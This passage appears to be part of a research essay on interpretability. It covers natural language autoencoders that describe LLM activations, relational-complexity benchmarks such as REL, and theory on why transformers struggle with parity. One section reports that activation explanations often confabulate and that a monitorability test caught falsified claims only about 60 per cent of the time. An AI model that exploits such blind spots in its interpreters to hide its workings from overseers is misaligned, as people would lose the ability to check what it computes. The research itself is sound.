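A label can leave out even a simple relation, such as the character count in line breaking. T-Tech found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that is most active about 62 characters into a line, and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaks at about 69. The automatic labels for such features often sounded plausible but left out their role in tracking position. These features respond to the distance from the last line break, which a reader of short passages has no reason to measure.

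### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces whole sentences instead of labels. One language model receives an activation and describes it in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

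Šekrst and Geld argue that this measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. Parity shows the difference. "This string has an odd number of ones" might be enough to rebuild the parity network's activation, and "the answer is yes" might be enough for the coin-toss network. Neither sentence would need to mention the steps or the table that led to the answer, and the second would not show that nine variables were involved.

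The descriptions can also be false. In the original results, summarised in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), training didn't reduce the rate of false claims about the input text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made the descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

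In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the method can separate true claims from false ones. The rebuilding model compared each description with the real activation. It ranked the right description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons, but ranked it above a copy with one claim falsified only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result could easily be chance. The false claims were about the conversation, so a person could check them by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing.

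In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method to make fewer false claims and to use activations from more than one layer. Using several layers could help with hidden relations, because intermediate results such as a running parity may appear in one layer and not in another.

Changing the intermediate results is a better way to find out what a value depends on. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This showed that the answer depended partly on which state the model had represented, which a label on the answer alone couldn't show. But finding an interaction among eight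 variables this way would require changing them in combination, and eight variables with two values each have 256 combinations.

### Testing models on relations with many variables

The hidden gap matters only if models have concepts that relate many variables. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* gives the most direct evidence on this. It defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent quantities that a reasoner must consider at the same time, each in its own role, to carry out a step. It treats this as separate from the difficulty of working out each quantity. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025.

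| Task | Complexity, by REL's count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a number grid where each row rises or falls by a fixed amount | 2 | Still 91% in the largest grids |
| Complete a grid where every row has the same numbers in a different order | Length of the row | Two of the three models at chance with 30 numbers in a row |
| Complete a grid where the last number in a row is the sum of the others, some with a minus sign | Length of the row | 21% for the best model with nine numbers in a row |
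| Find the distantly related species that share a stretch of DNA | Number of such species | 35% with 4 species, 1% with 25 |
| Decide whether a set of molecules all have the same formula | 2 | 56% with 5 molecules, 71% with 50 |
| Name the molecules missing from a set with the same formula | Grows with the set | 30% of them found with 5 molecules given, 21% with 50 |

Random guessing would score 12.5 per cent on the grids. Input size can't explain these results, since larger grids and longer lists of molecules reduced accuracy only a little when relational complexity stayed at two. In the species task, the number of species explained more of the variation in accuracy than prompt length, DNA length or how closely related the species were.

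But REL doesn't count complexity consistently. The molecules task gets a count of two because a solver can check the molecules one at a time against a shared formula. A solver can also add up a row one number at a time, yet the row sum gets a count equal to the row's length. By Halford and colleagues' rule, which uses the hardest step of the easiest strategy, both tasks have low complexity. The models also did badly on the row sum in the smallest grids, where each row has only three numbers. GPT-5.2 got 24.8 per cent of these sums right when the numbers had five digits, so high arity can't be the main cause of the errors.

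The scoring in the species task is a problem because an answer counts only if it lists exactly the right species. A model that judged each species separately, and was right 77 per cent of the time, would get all 4 right in 35 per cent of cases and all 25 right in 0.1 per cent. The real models got all 25 right in 1 per cent of cases. Their decline is therefore no steeper than separate judgements would produce, even with no limit on relating species to one another.

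Accuracy also falls when a task has more steps but the same arity. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) asked five models about phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". Each link in the chain is a relation between two people. Average accuracy was 93.0 per cent with two links and 82.4 per cent with five.

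A further REL task avoids most of these problems, because it tests interactions directly. GPT-5.2 saw a table of measurements for every combination of a few mutations in a protein, and had to choose the best description of how the mutations affect each other. In one example, the normal protein scores 2.401, the two single mutants score 1.752 and 1.249, and the double mutant scores 0.567. The interaction is

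0.567 − 1.752 − 1.249 + 2.401 = −0.033

which is tiny compared with the range of the scores, so the right answer is that the mutations act independently.

| Mutations | GPT-5.2's accuracy across the datasets | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77–83% | 33% |
| 3 | 16–35% | 25% |
| 4 | 40–47% | 25% |
| 5 | 13–16% | 25% |
| 6 | 7–12% | 25% |

This is better evidence of difficulty with interactions, and accuracy fell sharply from two mutations to three. But it rose again at four, and at five and six it was below chance, which is about 25 per cent. A model that couldn't work out the answers would score about that by guessing, so something about the descriptions probably steered it towards wrong answers. The number of mutations also changes the kinds of description available.

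Raising the reasoning limit from about 4,000 tokens to about 16,000 typically added only two or three percentage points on two of the grid tasks. A prompt that divided the species task into four steps raised accuracy from 45 to 65 per cent with 4 species, but made no difference with 25. GPT-5.4, a newer model, found only 9 per cent of the missing molecules, even with access to chemistry software. A larger share of the molecules it named were correct than with GPT-5.2, so it may have stopped too early. Stronger models released since then may do better on all these tasks.

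### Why transformers find parity hard to learn

REL tests whether a model can use a relation given in its prompt. It does not test whether training puts such relations into the weights, and the theory on that question is mostly about parity.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, use a measure called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a rule on a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if someone flipped them one at a time. For parity on eight bits it is always eight. Applying their definitions to eight-bit strings gives these values:

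| Rule | Variables linked | Average sensitivity | Strings where no single flip matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 256 |
| There are more ones than zeros | 9 | 2.2 | 130 of 256 |
| The number of ones is odd | 9 | 8 | 0 of 256 |

Transformers can represent parity with hand-chosen weights, but in practice training on long strings fails to find such weights. Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough strings, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly has many strings where no single bit flip matters. Parity has no such strings, so training would have to start from the wrong kind of rule and reach a vanishingly small region of possible weights. In their experiments, the bias toward insensitive rules persisted after training.

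*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives a related reason. When a transformer's weights compute a highly sensitive rule, a small change to them greatly increases the error, and this effect gets stronger as the strings get longer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on the finding that transformers can learn parity through a shortcut, by memorising which totals are odd. The answer then has to switch back and forth as the total rises from 0 to 1 to 2, which requires larger and more delicately balanced weights.

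Parity is hard because every bit matters in every case, not because high arity is difficult in general. The rule "more ones than zeros" links as many variables as parity does, and Kövér and colleagues' transformers learned it reliably. Their proof also covers the first-bit rule, which links only two variables, when the strings are long.

A model that can write out its working has an easier task. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five objects. This task is related to parity but harder, with 60 possible running answers instead of two. Models that wrote down the running answer after every item solved series of all lengths from 8 to 128. When He and colleagues erased this text, the same models did no better than guessing. On such tasks the breakdown into steps has to be in the text, where a person might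 be able to follow it, though their proofs don't require the text to be readable.

Commercial models also have trouble with parity when they must answer immediately. In January 2026, Sato reported in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* that GPT-5.2 gave the correct parity for every string of up to four bits but the wrong one for 11000, which has two ones. One mistake doesn't show how often the model fails on five bits, and newer models may well get this string right. Still, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 in the same study, so its limit on parity was low by comparison.

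### How large the hidden gap might be

These results could mean that the hidden gap is small. If training steers models away from rules in which every variable always matters, people should be able to learn most of the models' concepts by breaking them down or using good approximations. If a model can't reliably interpret an interaction among five mutations, it seems unlikely to reason routinely with concepts that relate ten variables.

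The gap could also grow as models improve. A model that can't work out a new relation from a prompt may still have learned others over months of training. Models that write out long chains of steps can apply relations they couldn't handle in one pass. If they get better at this, they could use concepts whose breakdowns are far too long for a person to learn.

A preference for insensitive rules also allows high arity in rare cases. For example, the rule "at least two of the first three bits are 1" links four variables and is easy to grasp. If a single exception changes the answer for 11111111 to no, the relation links all nine variables and cannot be recovered from smaller tables, although the answer has changed for only one string in 256.

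Someone who labelled this concept "at least two of the first three" would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. A check on 24 random strings, the number of cases in the test with GPT-5, would miss the exception about nine times out of ten. This concept is still easy to explain once somebody finds the exception. A model with thousands of such exceptions, each depending on a different combination of variables, would be much harder to explain, but its labels could look just as accurate.
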